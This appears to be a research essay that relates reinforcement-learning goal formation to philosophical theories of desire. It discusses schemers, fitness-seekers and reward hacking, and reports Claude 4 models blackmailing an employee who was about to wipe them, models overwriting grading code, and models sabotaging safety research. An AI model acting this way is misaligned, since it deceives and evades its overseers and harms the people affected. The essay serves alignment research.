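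Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to give the mouse more training levels where the cheese was away from the corner. They estimated the agent's regret on each level, which is the best possible score minus the agent's actual score, and a second program chose high-regret levels for further training. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret mainly where the two are apart, so it gets more of those levels. They proved that an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret must also score close to the best possible on any mix of the available levels. In practice, all their regret-based methods taught the mouse to prefer cheese to the corner when only 1% of the original levels separated the two. The strongest method still did so in all three mazes when the share was 1 in 100,000.

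However, that method used a program that calculated the best possible score on every level, which can rarely be done outside a simple game. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the mazes. It also assumes that someone can create levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Engineers may be able to use it even if they haven't considered that the agent might learn to seek the end of the level instead of the coin, but only if the coin can sometimes appear elsewhere.

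### Strong features and earlier training

The feature sizes in the coin example are made up, but feature sizes can be estimated for real networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

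Their model of these preferences resembles the coin example, with extra terms for features that the networks confuse. Training raises the value of each feature in proportion to its strength, which in the coin example would be 1 for the coin and 4 for the end. The strengths that best fitted the real agents were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the mouse that chose the yellow gem had favoured colour, so the preferences probably depend on the particular features and not on colour or shape in general.

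Many of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, they still valued features of the first object, even when those features no longer brought reward. These preferences resemble the longing for the sea that Allport's banker kept after he no longer needed the wages. In Brown and Young's model, training on a new object changes the values of that object's features and barely changes the old ones. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's unshared feature much less than it otherwise would have. An agent that already likes red will go to a red ring for its colour and get the reward, which leaves little for it to learn about rings.

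So an agent's goals can depend on rewards that stopped long ago. It is less clear how much the order of training matters, because a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. All the agents also used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm.

### Means that the reward function treats as ends

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but an agent can also learn an unintended goal because the reward function rewards it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study functions that reward a means as though it were an end. Engineers sometimes write such functions deliberately, because frequent small rewards speed up learning. They can also produce one by accident when they infer a reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for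 her health, a program may infer that she likes the taste of vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge each step partly by what it will lead to, a standard method that ignores this can treat everything that leads to a reward as rewarding in itself.

The main example shows how pursuing the means to an end can go wrong, even though it would seem to bring the agent closer to that end. An agent waits in one place, where it has a small chance at each step of reaching a halfway point. Each step at the halfway point gives a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay there or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to wait. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100 and the goal gives a reward of 100. If the agent goes straight on, a full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

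If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for each step at the halfway point, staying there forever yields 5 per step, while completing rounds yields only about 1.03. The agent that gets the most reward therefore never goes on to the goal, and the correct reward function would give it −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the end but can easily repeat the means.

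Marklund and colleagues find a real case in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a reward function learned from human feedback, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward function gives reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, the AI could keep setting one-minute exercises and never cure anyone, since cured patients leave.

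The agent on the ladder resembles Mill's miser, except that the miser wanted money as a means before wanting it for itself, while the agent may never have wanted the key. The people who gave the feedback valued the ladder as a means, and they can still value it that way when the agent treats it as an end.

One of Langosco and colleagues' agents is more like the miser. It got reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying. The agent came to pursue the means even though the reward function rewarded only the end. But it may have skipped the stage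 of wanting keys only as a means, because a policy gradient could have strengthened key-collecting before the agent had any interest in chests.

Evolution may have done something similar with people. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists often explain the desire for food this way. Food is a means to leaving descendants, but animals that want it for its own sake do better than animals that would have to work out its use. If so, people don't have to learn to want food as a means to pleasure, which supports Hume's view that hunger is directed at food from the start.

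### Whether these goals derive from reward

In the coin example, the agent would not have acquired its goal without reward. Both weights would have stayed at 0, and it would have kept advancing half the time. But reward did not favour the end of the level over the coin, since the engineers could have written the scoring code to check for either one without changing any number in training. The agent prefers the end to the coin because of the sizes of the features.

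Whether the goal derives from reward therefore depends on which alternative it is being compared with. The agent's pursuit of the end of the level depends on what the engineers rewarded, since it would have learned to stay put if they had rewarded that. Its preference for the end over the coin does not depend on what they rewarded, but it would have if they had moved the coin often enough in training.

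Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call training ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it could produce one with the wrong goal. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because such a method has no tendency towards either goal. Real methods usually tend towards one of them. In the coin example, the policy gradient reliably produces an agent that prefers the end, though an observer who knew only the rewards could not have predicted this.

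The same thing could happen to a girl who has eaten mango only in her grandmother's kitchen. She might grow up especially fond of mango, or of the kitchen. A genetic hedonist could trace either fondness to pleasure, at least loosely, but we could not predict which she would develop, even from a complete record of how much pleasure she felt and when. Mill's theory had a similar difficulty with people who love old stamps but not train tickets.

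### What behaviour cannot settle

We learn more from moving the coin than from watching the agent in training, but a test can only distinguish between goals that lead to different behaviour in that test. When the CoinRun agent ran to the end of ordinary levels, it could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall. The test with the passable wall distinguished between those two goals but left other possibilities open. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive a theoretical limit on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new surroundings from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that the agent is guided by a model of the world.

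A strange goal can also look like a mistaken belief. An agent that runs past a coin may not want coins, or it may want them and fail to recognise one in the middle of a level. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell these apart by using probes to recover their language model's map of the grid, then checking its wrong moves against that map. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's map, so those errors probably came from a poor map and not from a different goal.

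An agent may also have no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is following a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. In a small grid, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading competently to the wrong place were goal-directed, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

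*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) avoids the problem by training an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of simple tests that a person can read. The agent reliably reached a goal that was always in the top right corner, past lava that never moved. But the tree contained only rules for avoiding lava and for keeping an empty space on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers put the goal and the lava in random places during training, the agent learned to solve the new levels too.

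Large neural networks are much harder to interpret. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simple probes on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and recovered its plans for which squares to step onto and where to push the boxes. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes on a network's deeper layers identified the current subgoal behind a sequence of moves about half the time, although the training data never stated the subgoals.

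A probe can recover information that a network has not computed. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used probes to recover the distance to a goal in a maze, and they scored at least 0.997 out of 1 even when given only the goal's raw coordinates or a random scrambling of them. The probe had learned to compute the distance itself. A network may also contain information that it does not use. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity at single layers, in the places where their probes had found the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at other points in the text.

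Even when an agent uses information about something, it may not want that thing. The CoinRun agent had to track enemies to avoid them, so finding the coin's position in its network with a probe would not show that the agent was pursuing the coin.

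## Which goals training favours

An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the end of the level can earn the same reward, so we can't infer from the reward alone which of them training will produce. Similarly, a mother who loves her baby and a mother who only wants the pleasure of looking after him may both keep him alive. Sober and Wilson argued that evolution would probably have favoured the mother who loves him. Similar reasoning applies to trained agents, but it can suggest that training favours the agent that wants reward.

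### How evolution might make parents care

Sober and Wilson's argument in *Unto Others* (1998) depends on reliability. They think that a direct design, in which parents want their children's welfare for its own sake, was as available to evolution as an indirect one that works through the parents' own pleasure, and needed about the same energy. But parents who neglect their children rarely have grandchildren, so evolution should favour whichever design fails less often.

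Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds four arguments about reliability in Sober and Wilson's book and thinks three of them are weak. In the indirect design, the belief that a child is in trouble has to cause distress, and Sober and Wilson point out that this link will sometimes fail. The feelings also have to be strong enough. Seeing a child do well, for example, must please a parent more than chocolate ice cream does. Stich answers that fear has the same problems. We could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, but we evolved fear instead, and a tiger frightens us more than a stubbed toe does. Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both kinds of motive would be more reliable than a parent with one, much as a backup system makes a spacecraft safer. Stich replies that backups have drawbacks and that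 evolution often does without them. People have no backup heart, for example.

Stich considers the remaining argument powerful. This argument, which Garson relies on, is that a pleasure-seeking parent would stop looking after her baby if she no longer believed that doing so made her feel better. One miserable night need not destroy this belief, since she may decide that she comforted the baby the wrong way and try something else the next day. But misleading evidence or a foolish theory could still destroy it.

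Stich replies that the belief might be unshakeable. He argues that minds contain belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that ordinary evidence can't change. If Noam Chomsky is right, the grammatical rules we follow when we speak are of this kind, because holding a mistaken theory about them doesn't change how we talk. Some psychologists think that children are born with similar assumptions about physical objects, which still affect their judgements after they learn better physics. Evolution could have given parents an equally fixed belief that caring for a child will make them feel better. Such parents would want their children's welfare only as a means to feeling better, but they would be as dependable as loving parents. Stich claims only that the evolutionary argument can't rule out this possibility.

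Garson argues that the unshakeable belief is still an extra part that can fail, for example if a mutation prevents it from developing. He adds that even a very small difference in fitness can have large effects over enough time. That is true, but a small hidden disadvantage of the direct design could cancel out a very small advantage, and nobody has measured either.

Garson points out that the argument also doesn't apply to reinforcement hedonism, which is about how desires are maintained and is compatible with parents loving their children for the children's sake. Even if the argument showed that evolution favours love over pleasure-seeking, pleasure might still be what makes the love last.

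### Motives that cause their own selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the behavioral selection model to examine what training favours. It treats an AI's decisions as produced by cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect what it does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, and the model predicts that a pattern will tend to gain influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. The model defines a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to a certain result. A motivation can be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

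Their example is an AI that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model. The main causes and effects run in this order:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after release → long-term results

A pattern has "influence after release" if it still affects what the AI does once people are using it. To apply the model, we pick something the AI might want, work out what it would do in training if it wanted that, and follow the arrows to see whether those actions would give the motive more influence. An AI that wants reward will write code that scores well, and training will strengthen whatever produced the code, including the desire for reward. An AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible in fifty years may write the same code. If it understands that its goal must survive training for it to pursue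 paperclips later, it has a good reason to score well now.

The model also covers goals aimed at side effects of reward. Suppose the training program copies each reward into a log file, and the AI wants the number in the file to be high. If the AI can edit the file, it may do that and neglect its coding work, in which case training will not strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the file, the only way to raise the number is to earn more reward, so training favours the motive as much as a desire for reward itself. Whether training favours a goal can therefore depend on what else the AI can do.

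Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motives that can fit training as well as possible:

| Family | What the AI ultimately wants | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence after release, or something that closely causes it, such as reward | Keep doing what training would reward |
| Schemers | Something that influence would later bring, such as paperclips | Try to gain lasting power |
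| Mixtures of narrower motives | Many things, such as passing tests in one kind of task and flattering the grader in another | Depends on the mixture |

The motive the engineers intended may not be in any of these families. If some of the tests are wrong, an AI that only wants to write correct code will fail them, and training will favour an AI that passes. But the advantage may be small, and training rarely finds the highest-scoring behaviour possible, so it can still produce the intended motive.

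Mallen and Shlegeris also mention an agent that is more like a psychological hedonist than any of these. It wants certain patterns of activity in its own network that accompanied success in training, much as happiness might accompany success in people. In training it would behave roughly as a fitness-seeker does, but it would enter Nozick's experience machine if offered the chance.

### Varieties of fitness-seeker

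Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. In *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), Mallen argues that anyone who expects training to produce reward-seekers should consider some closely related kinds about as likely.

The usual reward-seeker wants a high reward for the present episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. But a policy gradient can strengthen each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

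Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount. An agent might care only about the return on the action it is taking now. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of its answer, so without discounting every action has the same return, and this agent behaves like the usual reward-seeker. The two agents could behave differently if the training program limits how much it strengthens any one action, as some common methods do. Mallen thinks the agent that cares only about its current action might be safer, since one action is rarely enough to seize control of anything. He doesn't find this very reassuring, though, because the agent might still cooperate with itself from one action to the next.

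Other agents might want to do better than their competitors. Some training methods have the agent attempt the same task several times and strengthen the behaviour in attempts that score above average. If the agent could sabotage the other attempts during one of them, it would lower the average and so raise its relative score, even though its own reward stayed the same. Training would then favour an agent that wants to get more reward than the other attempts, rather than one that just wants a lot of reward.

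An influence-seeker wants to be the AI that is used after release, and will give up reward for this if necessary. To distinguish it from a reward-seeker, developers could run what Mallen calls an honest test, truthfully offering the AI control over its own training in an isolated container, where it could set its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even knowing that developers would then try to remove its reward-seeking. An influence-seeker would refuse, to avoid losing its chance of being used after release.

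Developers who find a reward-seeker this way may make the problem worse by training it until it passes the test. The result could be an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that has merely learned not to believe the offer. Testing before release also selects for agents that want to be released.

A reward-seeker's behaviour after release is harder to predict, since there may be no reward to seek. It might act as if it were still in training, even if it thought that unlikely. During training, an agent that stopped seeking reward whenever it thought training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward, which creates some pressure to keep seeking it. This pressure may be weak if the agent is more certain after release that training is over than it ever was during training.

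All these agents are idealisations, and Mallen expects real motives to be mixed. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described the misbehaviour that raises current models' scores as "somewhat incoherent", but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

### Whether reliability favours wanting the task

Sober and Wilson's argument might seem to favour agents that want to do their tasks. A reward-seeker does a task only because it believes the task will bring reward, just as the pleasure-seeking parent looks after her baby only because she expects to feel better. An agent that wants the task done doesn't need that belief, so it will do the task even if it has no idea how the grader works.

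But losing the belief has different effects in the two cases. Evolution selects parents, roughly, for how many of their children survive, not for how much pleasure they feel. A mother who stops looking after her baby because it no longer pleases her will probably have fewer descendants, even if she is right about her feelings. Training, however, selects agents for reward. A reward-seeker that correctly notices that the task no longer brings reward, and switches to something that does, will score higher than an agent that carries on with the task.

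The argument therefore favours wanting the thing that selection depends on, or something close to it. For a parent this is the child's survival, and for a trained agent it is reward. An agent that wants to do its task is in some ways more like the pleasure-seeking parent, because what it wants leads to success only as long as a further condition holds, which in the agent's case is that the grader is accurate.

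Reliability still favours an agent that wants to do the task if a reward-seeker often misjudges the grader. Suppose two equally skilled agents work for a grader that rewards the wrong answer in 5% of tasks. The first wants to do the task and always gives the right answer, so it gets reward in 95% of tasks. The second wants reward and looks for the grader's errors. It spots 60% of them and gives the wrong answer that the grader will reward. But it also has false alarms, where it gives a wrong answer although the grader would have rewarded the right one.

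| Tasks the grader gets wrong | False alarms, as a share of the other tasks | Reward for the agent that wants the task | Reward for the reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 95% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 98.6% |

With the less accurate grader, training favours the reward-seeker if its false-alarm rate is below about 3.2%. If the grader is wrong in only 1% of tasks, the rate has to be below about 0.6%. Training therefore favours reward-seekers less as grading becomes more accurate, and more as they understand graders better. Thinking about the grader also takes extra reasoning, so the reward-seeker would do worse than the table shows if the engineers penalised long reasoning.

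An agent can benefit from a grader's errors without wanting reward. If the tests for one kind of program always contain the same mistake, training can teach the agent to reproduce that mistake without considering reward. Such errors favour a mixture of narrow motives as much as they favour reward-seeking. Wanting reward helps most when the errors differ from task to task and the agent has to work out what each grader will accept.

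The unshakeable belief that Stich imagines also has a counterpart in AI. Redwood Research describes an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant and wants to do what users intend. But training has led it to believe that users want whatever earns reward, so it behaves mostly like a reward-seeker, even though its ultimate desire is to help. If a user convinced it that the highest-scoring answer was not the one they wanted, it might behave better, whereas a reward-seeker wouldn't care. But if its belief were as hard to change as the one Stich imagines, this test wouldn't distinguish the two AIs.

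### How reward-seeking could spread across tasks

Another reason varied training might favour reward-seeking is that an agent facing a new kind of task may have no narrow motive that fits, but may still be able to guess what will score well. If it acts on the guess and succeeds, training strengthens the general aim that produced the guess, which the agent can use again on the next new task.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It counts an attempt as reward-seeking if the agent reasons about getting reward and acts accordingly, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Schemers therefore count as well. The average reward on a task is

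*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

where *p* is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, *a* is its average reward when it does, and *b* is its average reward when it doesn't. Training can raise or lower *p*, and it can improve *a* and *b*. The agent improves faster at whichever approach it uses more often, and progress on one task can carry over to others.

For example, suppose an agent reasons about reward in only 1% of attempts (*p*), and gets reward 60% of the time when it does (*a*) and 20% of the time when it doesn't (*b*). As with the coin agent, a logistic curve turns an adjustable number into each probability, and training takes average steps of size 1. For simplicity, *a* stays at 60%. The first step then raises the number behind *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), which is about 0.004, and the number behind *b* by (1 − *p*)*b*(1 − *b*), which is about 0.16. The ordinary approach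 improves much faster because the agent uses it in 99% of attempts.

Suppose the agent trains on a hundred such tasks at once. If reward-seeking carries over fully from each task to all the others, the hundred small pushes towards it add up to about 0.4. If ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all, it improves on each task no faster than before.

| Steps | One task: ordinary success | One task: reward-seeking | 100 tasks: ordinary success | 100 tasks: reward-seeking |
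|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.01% | 30% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 39% | 1.02% | 38% | 97% |

With one task, the ordinary approach overtakes reward-seeking at the ninth step, and training then begins to discourage reward-seeking while it is still rare. With a hundred tasks, reward-seeking takes over before the ordinary approach catches up.

In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, which also let *a* improve, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The number of tasks required forms a nearly straight line against the starting probability when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the probability multiplies the number of tasks by roughly the same factor. Similar lines appeared when the simulated tasks differed in difficulty and progress carried over better between similar tasks. The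 slopes are more informative than the task counts, because the simulations included a scaling factor that brought the different versions into line.

These results depend on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives the agent an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that a reward-seeker may still need ordinary skill at each task, in which case training might do better to improve that skill directly than to add reasoning about reward. The model also assumes that ordinary skill doesn't help a reward-seeker, which is unrealistic but makes it harder for reward-seeking to spread. *Physics of RL* proposes testing such assumptions on language models, but the scaling results come only from simulations.

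The same reader pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over very well between tasks and has nothing to do with wanting reward. This is a serious problem for using the model to predict reward-seeking. A desire to find out what the user wants and do it would be about as general as a desire for reward and could spread across tasks in the same way. The model leaves out this competitor because it compares reward-seeking only with skills that carry over no better. Training on varied tasks tends to favour some general aim over many narrow ones, but for that aim to be reward, training probably also needs grading errors that the agent can exploit or a starting model that already thinks about its grader.

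### Where selection makes no difference

A fitness-seeker and a schemer can behave identically throughout training, so their rewards can't favour either of them. Mallen argues that the fitness-seeker still has an advantage, because a schemer needs extra reasoning about whether pursuing reward serves its long-term goal. If pursuing reward always serves that goal in training, the schemer never has to act differently, and the unused reasoning may disappear. This resembles Sober and Wilson's objection that the pleasure-seeking parent has an extra part. But the parent does worse when its extra part fails, whereas a schemer that loses its extra reasoning scores just as well, so training does nothing to preserve it.

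If the schemer did lose this reasoning, it would be left wanting reward for its own sake, as Mill's miser comes to want money. This would reverse the order that genetic hedonism describes, because a desire for reward would have grown out of a desire for something else.

Training doesn't seem to make every possible goal roughly equally likely in real networks. Brown and Young's agents, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red things because of how their networks responded to shapes and colours, and counting the possible preferences would not have predicted this. This is a problem for some people's view that schemers are more likely because almost any long-term goal could give an agent a reason to score well in training, whereas only a few goals are close to reward. The number of possible goals matters only if training is roughly as likely to produce one as another.

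Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures, since a network might need fewer adjustable numbers to represent one aim than a separate motive for every kind of task. Speed favours the mixtures, because an agent that already has a motive for a task can act without working out what will be rewarded. Neither consideration helps much in choosing between a desire for reward and a desire to do what the user asks, because both are general aims. An agent that begins training with a good grasp of what people want from it may learn the desire to do what the user asks at least as easily as the desire for reward.

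The starting model also matters because training can strengthen only what the agent does. If the agent in the example had begun by reasoning about reward in one attempt out of 100,000 instead of one in 100, the same hundred tasks would have left reward-seeking almost as rare as before. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer", meaning that what a model finally learns can depend on which strategies it happened to try first. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models never learn some forms of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them during training. An agent that gets caught cheating a few times early on may likewise never discover a subtler version that would have worked.

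Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that when early events matter this much, a diagram of what causes reward is not enough to predict an agent's goals. Mallen later wrote that he should also have emphasised reflection and culture more, since for very capable AIs they may matter more than selection. People get much of what they want from those around them, like the boy who learns from his elders to want honour. Copies of an AI that can leave notes for each other might pass on goals in a similar way.

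Reflection could also change a reward-seeker's goals. It might find that "reward for this episode" means very little once nobody is assigning rewards. A slight concern for the distant future might then matter more to it, because that concern gives it a reason to preserve its own goals, whereas wanting reward now does not. Reward would have helped produce this agent, even if it never strengthened the goal the agent ended up with.

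## What language models learn before they are rewarded

A language model, unlike the mouse in the maze, has already learned from an enormous amount of text when reward training starts, so it can already write a sonnet, a bug report or a blackmail letter. It may have acquired goals from that text, and it has certainly learned a good deal about reward.

### Learning without reward

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each word in a text from the words before it. Next they train the model to imitate examples, mostly conversations in which an assistant answers the way the developers want. After that, they train it on reward by scoring answers the model writes itself.

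The training program adjusts the network by gradients throughout. For prediction and imitation, each adjustment follows

∇log π(w|s)

where *s* is the text so far and *w* is the word that actually came next. This is the policy gradient with two changes. The advantage *A* is missing, because nobody scores anything. And the program makes a word that somebody else wrote more likely, where a policy gradient would adjust the probability of something the model had tried.

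This makes a large difference to things the model rarely does. Suppose it does something in 1% of cases and, as in the earlier examples, a logistic curve turns one adjustable number into that probability. If the behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, an average policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the probability from 1% to only about 1.01%, because the model hardly ever tries the behaviour. Training the model to imitate one example, with the same step size, raises it to about 2.6%. Imitation can therefore give a model habits that it would take a long time to learn from reward alone.

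In Barto's terms, pretraining corrects the network rather than evaluating it, because it gives the network the right answer every time, whatever the network would have written. The formula above matches a policy gradient in which every word in the text has an advantage of 1, so accurate prediction could also be called a reward. But then "all goals come from reward" would mean only that all goals come from training, much as reinforcement hedonism becomes trivial if "pleasure" means whatever strengthens a desire.

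It is less obvious that a model has any goals before reward training. A model trained only to predict text will continue a saint's speech as readily as a villain's, so any goals seem to belong to the characters. The better evidence comes from models that have also imitated some conversations and so usually write as one character, the assistant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In one of their tests, a fictional dilemma, the model has an assigned goal and is reading a company's email, where it learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him.

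Kutasov and colleagues considered whether reward training had accidentally encouraged this behavior, and concluded that it mostly had not. Claude 4's safety training had consisted largely of ordinary chat, with almost nothing about acting through email and other tools. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in such a story. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a pretrained model further on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about AIs behaving well, then had it imitate a small set of ordinary transcripts. The documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% without any reward training.

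The instructions supplied the goal in this test, as they did for Arghal and colleagues' model in its grid. The documents changed what the model would do to achieve that goal. Still, a settled reluctance to blackmail people is at least as good a candidate for a goal, in the loose sense used so far, as a mouse's preference for yellow things. Reward may have influenced the model indirectly, because the transcripts came from Anthropic's reward training of other models. But both versions of the model imitated such transcripts, so this influence does not explain the difference between 65% and 19%.

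### Pretraining and inborn desires

If a model can acquire goals before it is rewarded, those goals are counterexamples to the claim that all its goals come from reward, just as a baby's inborn wish for milk would be a counterexample to genetic hedonism. Garson's reinforcement hedonism leaves open where desires come from, so these goals do not refute its counterpart for models. Reward might still determine which of a model's earlier goals survive.

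The policy-gradient formula gives this idea limited support. Reward training tends to remove a goal that lowers the model's score. On average, it neither strengthens nor weakens a goal that doesn't affect the score, so such a goal can last through any amount of reward training without reward maintaining it. The goal may still change by accident, because the same parameters serve many purposes.

In one respect, pretraining is more like growing up among other people than like birth, because a model picks up goals from text as the boy learns from his elders to want honour. If genetic hedonism were true of the people who wrote the text, we could trace the model's goals back to pleasure, but it would be the writers' pleasure. Genetic hedonism is about what a person's *own* desire for pleasure produced, so this origin would not support it.

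### Knowing about reward in advance

Turner argued that training would probably not produce reward-seekers, partly because he assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He was picturing something like a robot whose trainers press a button to reward it. He has since withdrawn that assumption for language models, which learn about reward during pretraining. If a language model thinks about reward while writing an answer that scores well, the update can strengthen that thought in the same way as it strengthens a robot's tendency to look for the bin.

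Turner also thinks that text may give a model a motive as well as the concept. A model might read that clever AIs always seek reward, come to see itself as a clever AI, and act accordingly. He now considers reward-seekers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce one unless someone tries to make one.

A model that became a reward-seeker by this route would resemble the imaginary woman who wants pleasure only because she has heard other people talk about it. Its goal would be about reward, but the idea of wanting reward would have come from its pretraining text. The mouse is the reverse case, since its goal came from reward but was about cheese. Turner suggests testing how much the text contributes by repeating the reward training on a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI. If that model also became a reward-seeker,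 the stereotype could not have been necessary.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a reward-seeker, but researchers have changed what a model reads about reward. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) by continuing the pretraining of several Anthropic models on invented documents. "Reward hacking" in these studies mostly means specification gaming. One set of documents described a Claude that is driven to maximise reward and often games its tasks, and the other described a Claude that follows the user's intent and never games them. The documents discussed this behaviour but gave no examples to copy. The main test used tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with reported faults. Other language models then evaluated the answers and the private reasoning behind them.

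| Model | Extra documents | Answers that gamed the task | Reasoning about getting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, from an internal series | None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| | Claude games tasks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| | Claude never does | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | None | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| | Claude games tasks | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| | Claude never does | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The results were less consistent in some of the other models. In one, the documents about a Claude that games tasks did not increase gaming, and in the smallest, which often went off topic, the other documents did not reduce gaming.

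Even the documents describing good behavior made models reason about reward somewhat more often. Hu and colleagues attribute this to passages arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. Those passages treat helpfulness as a means to reward, much as a psychological hedonist treats kindness as a means to pleasure. A model could learn from them to behave well in order to get reward, before its trainers have rewarded it for anything.

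Hu and colleagues then tested how much of this lasted through further training. After training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on documents about a Claude that games tasks tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model without the extra documents. More realistic training reduced such attempts to about zero and nearly eliminated the increase in deception. Smaller differences in how often the models gamed tasks or flattered people sometimes remained, more often after reward training than after training by imitation. They suggest this is because reward training works on answers the model itself generates, so it has less chance to correct behavior that is rare in those answers.

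In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained the models to imitate helpful answers, after which the models hardly ever reasoned about reward. They then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded gaming the task. All the models learned to game it, but those that had been trained before all this on documents about a reward-driven Claude reasoned about reward substantially more than the rest. The documents had left a tendency that was almost invisible until reward strengthened it, and Turner now thinks reward-seeking could arise this way. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model's training data would normally contain. The models are also well behind current ones. Newer models may have learned so much more about how developers train them that a few extra documents would make less difference, or they may be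 better at working out what the documents imply for their own behaviour.

### One shortcut, two descriptions

Experiments on language models suggest that what a model learns from a rewarded shortcut can depend on whether the shortcut was allowed, even if the reward is the same. Similarly, a boy who steals a biscuit enjoys it just as much as a boy whose aunt offered him one, but we would expect only the boy who stole to learn something about stealing.

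In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming tests, including sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit emergent misalignment. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a prompt during training that presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

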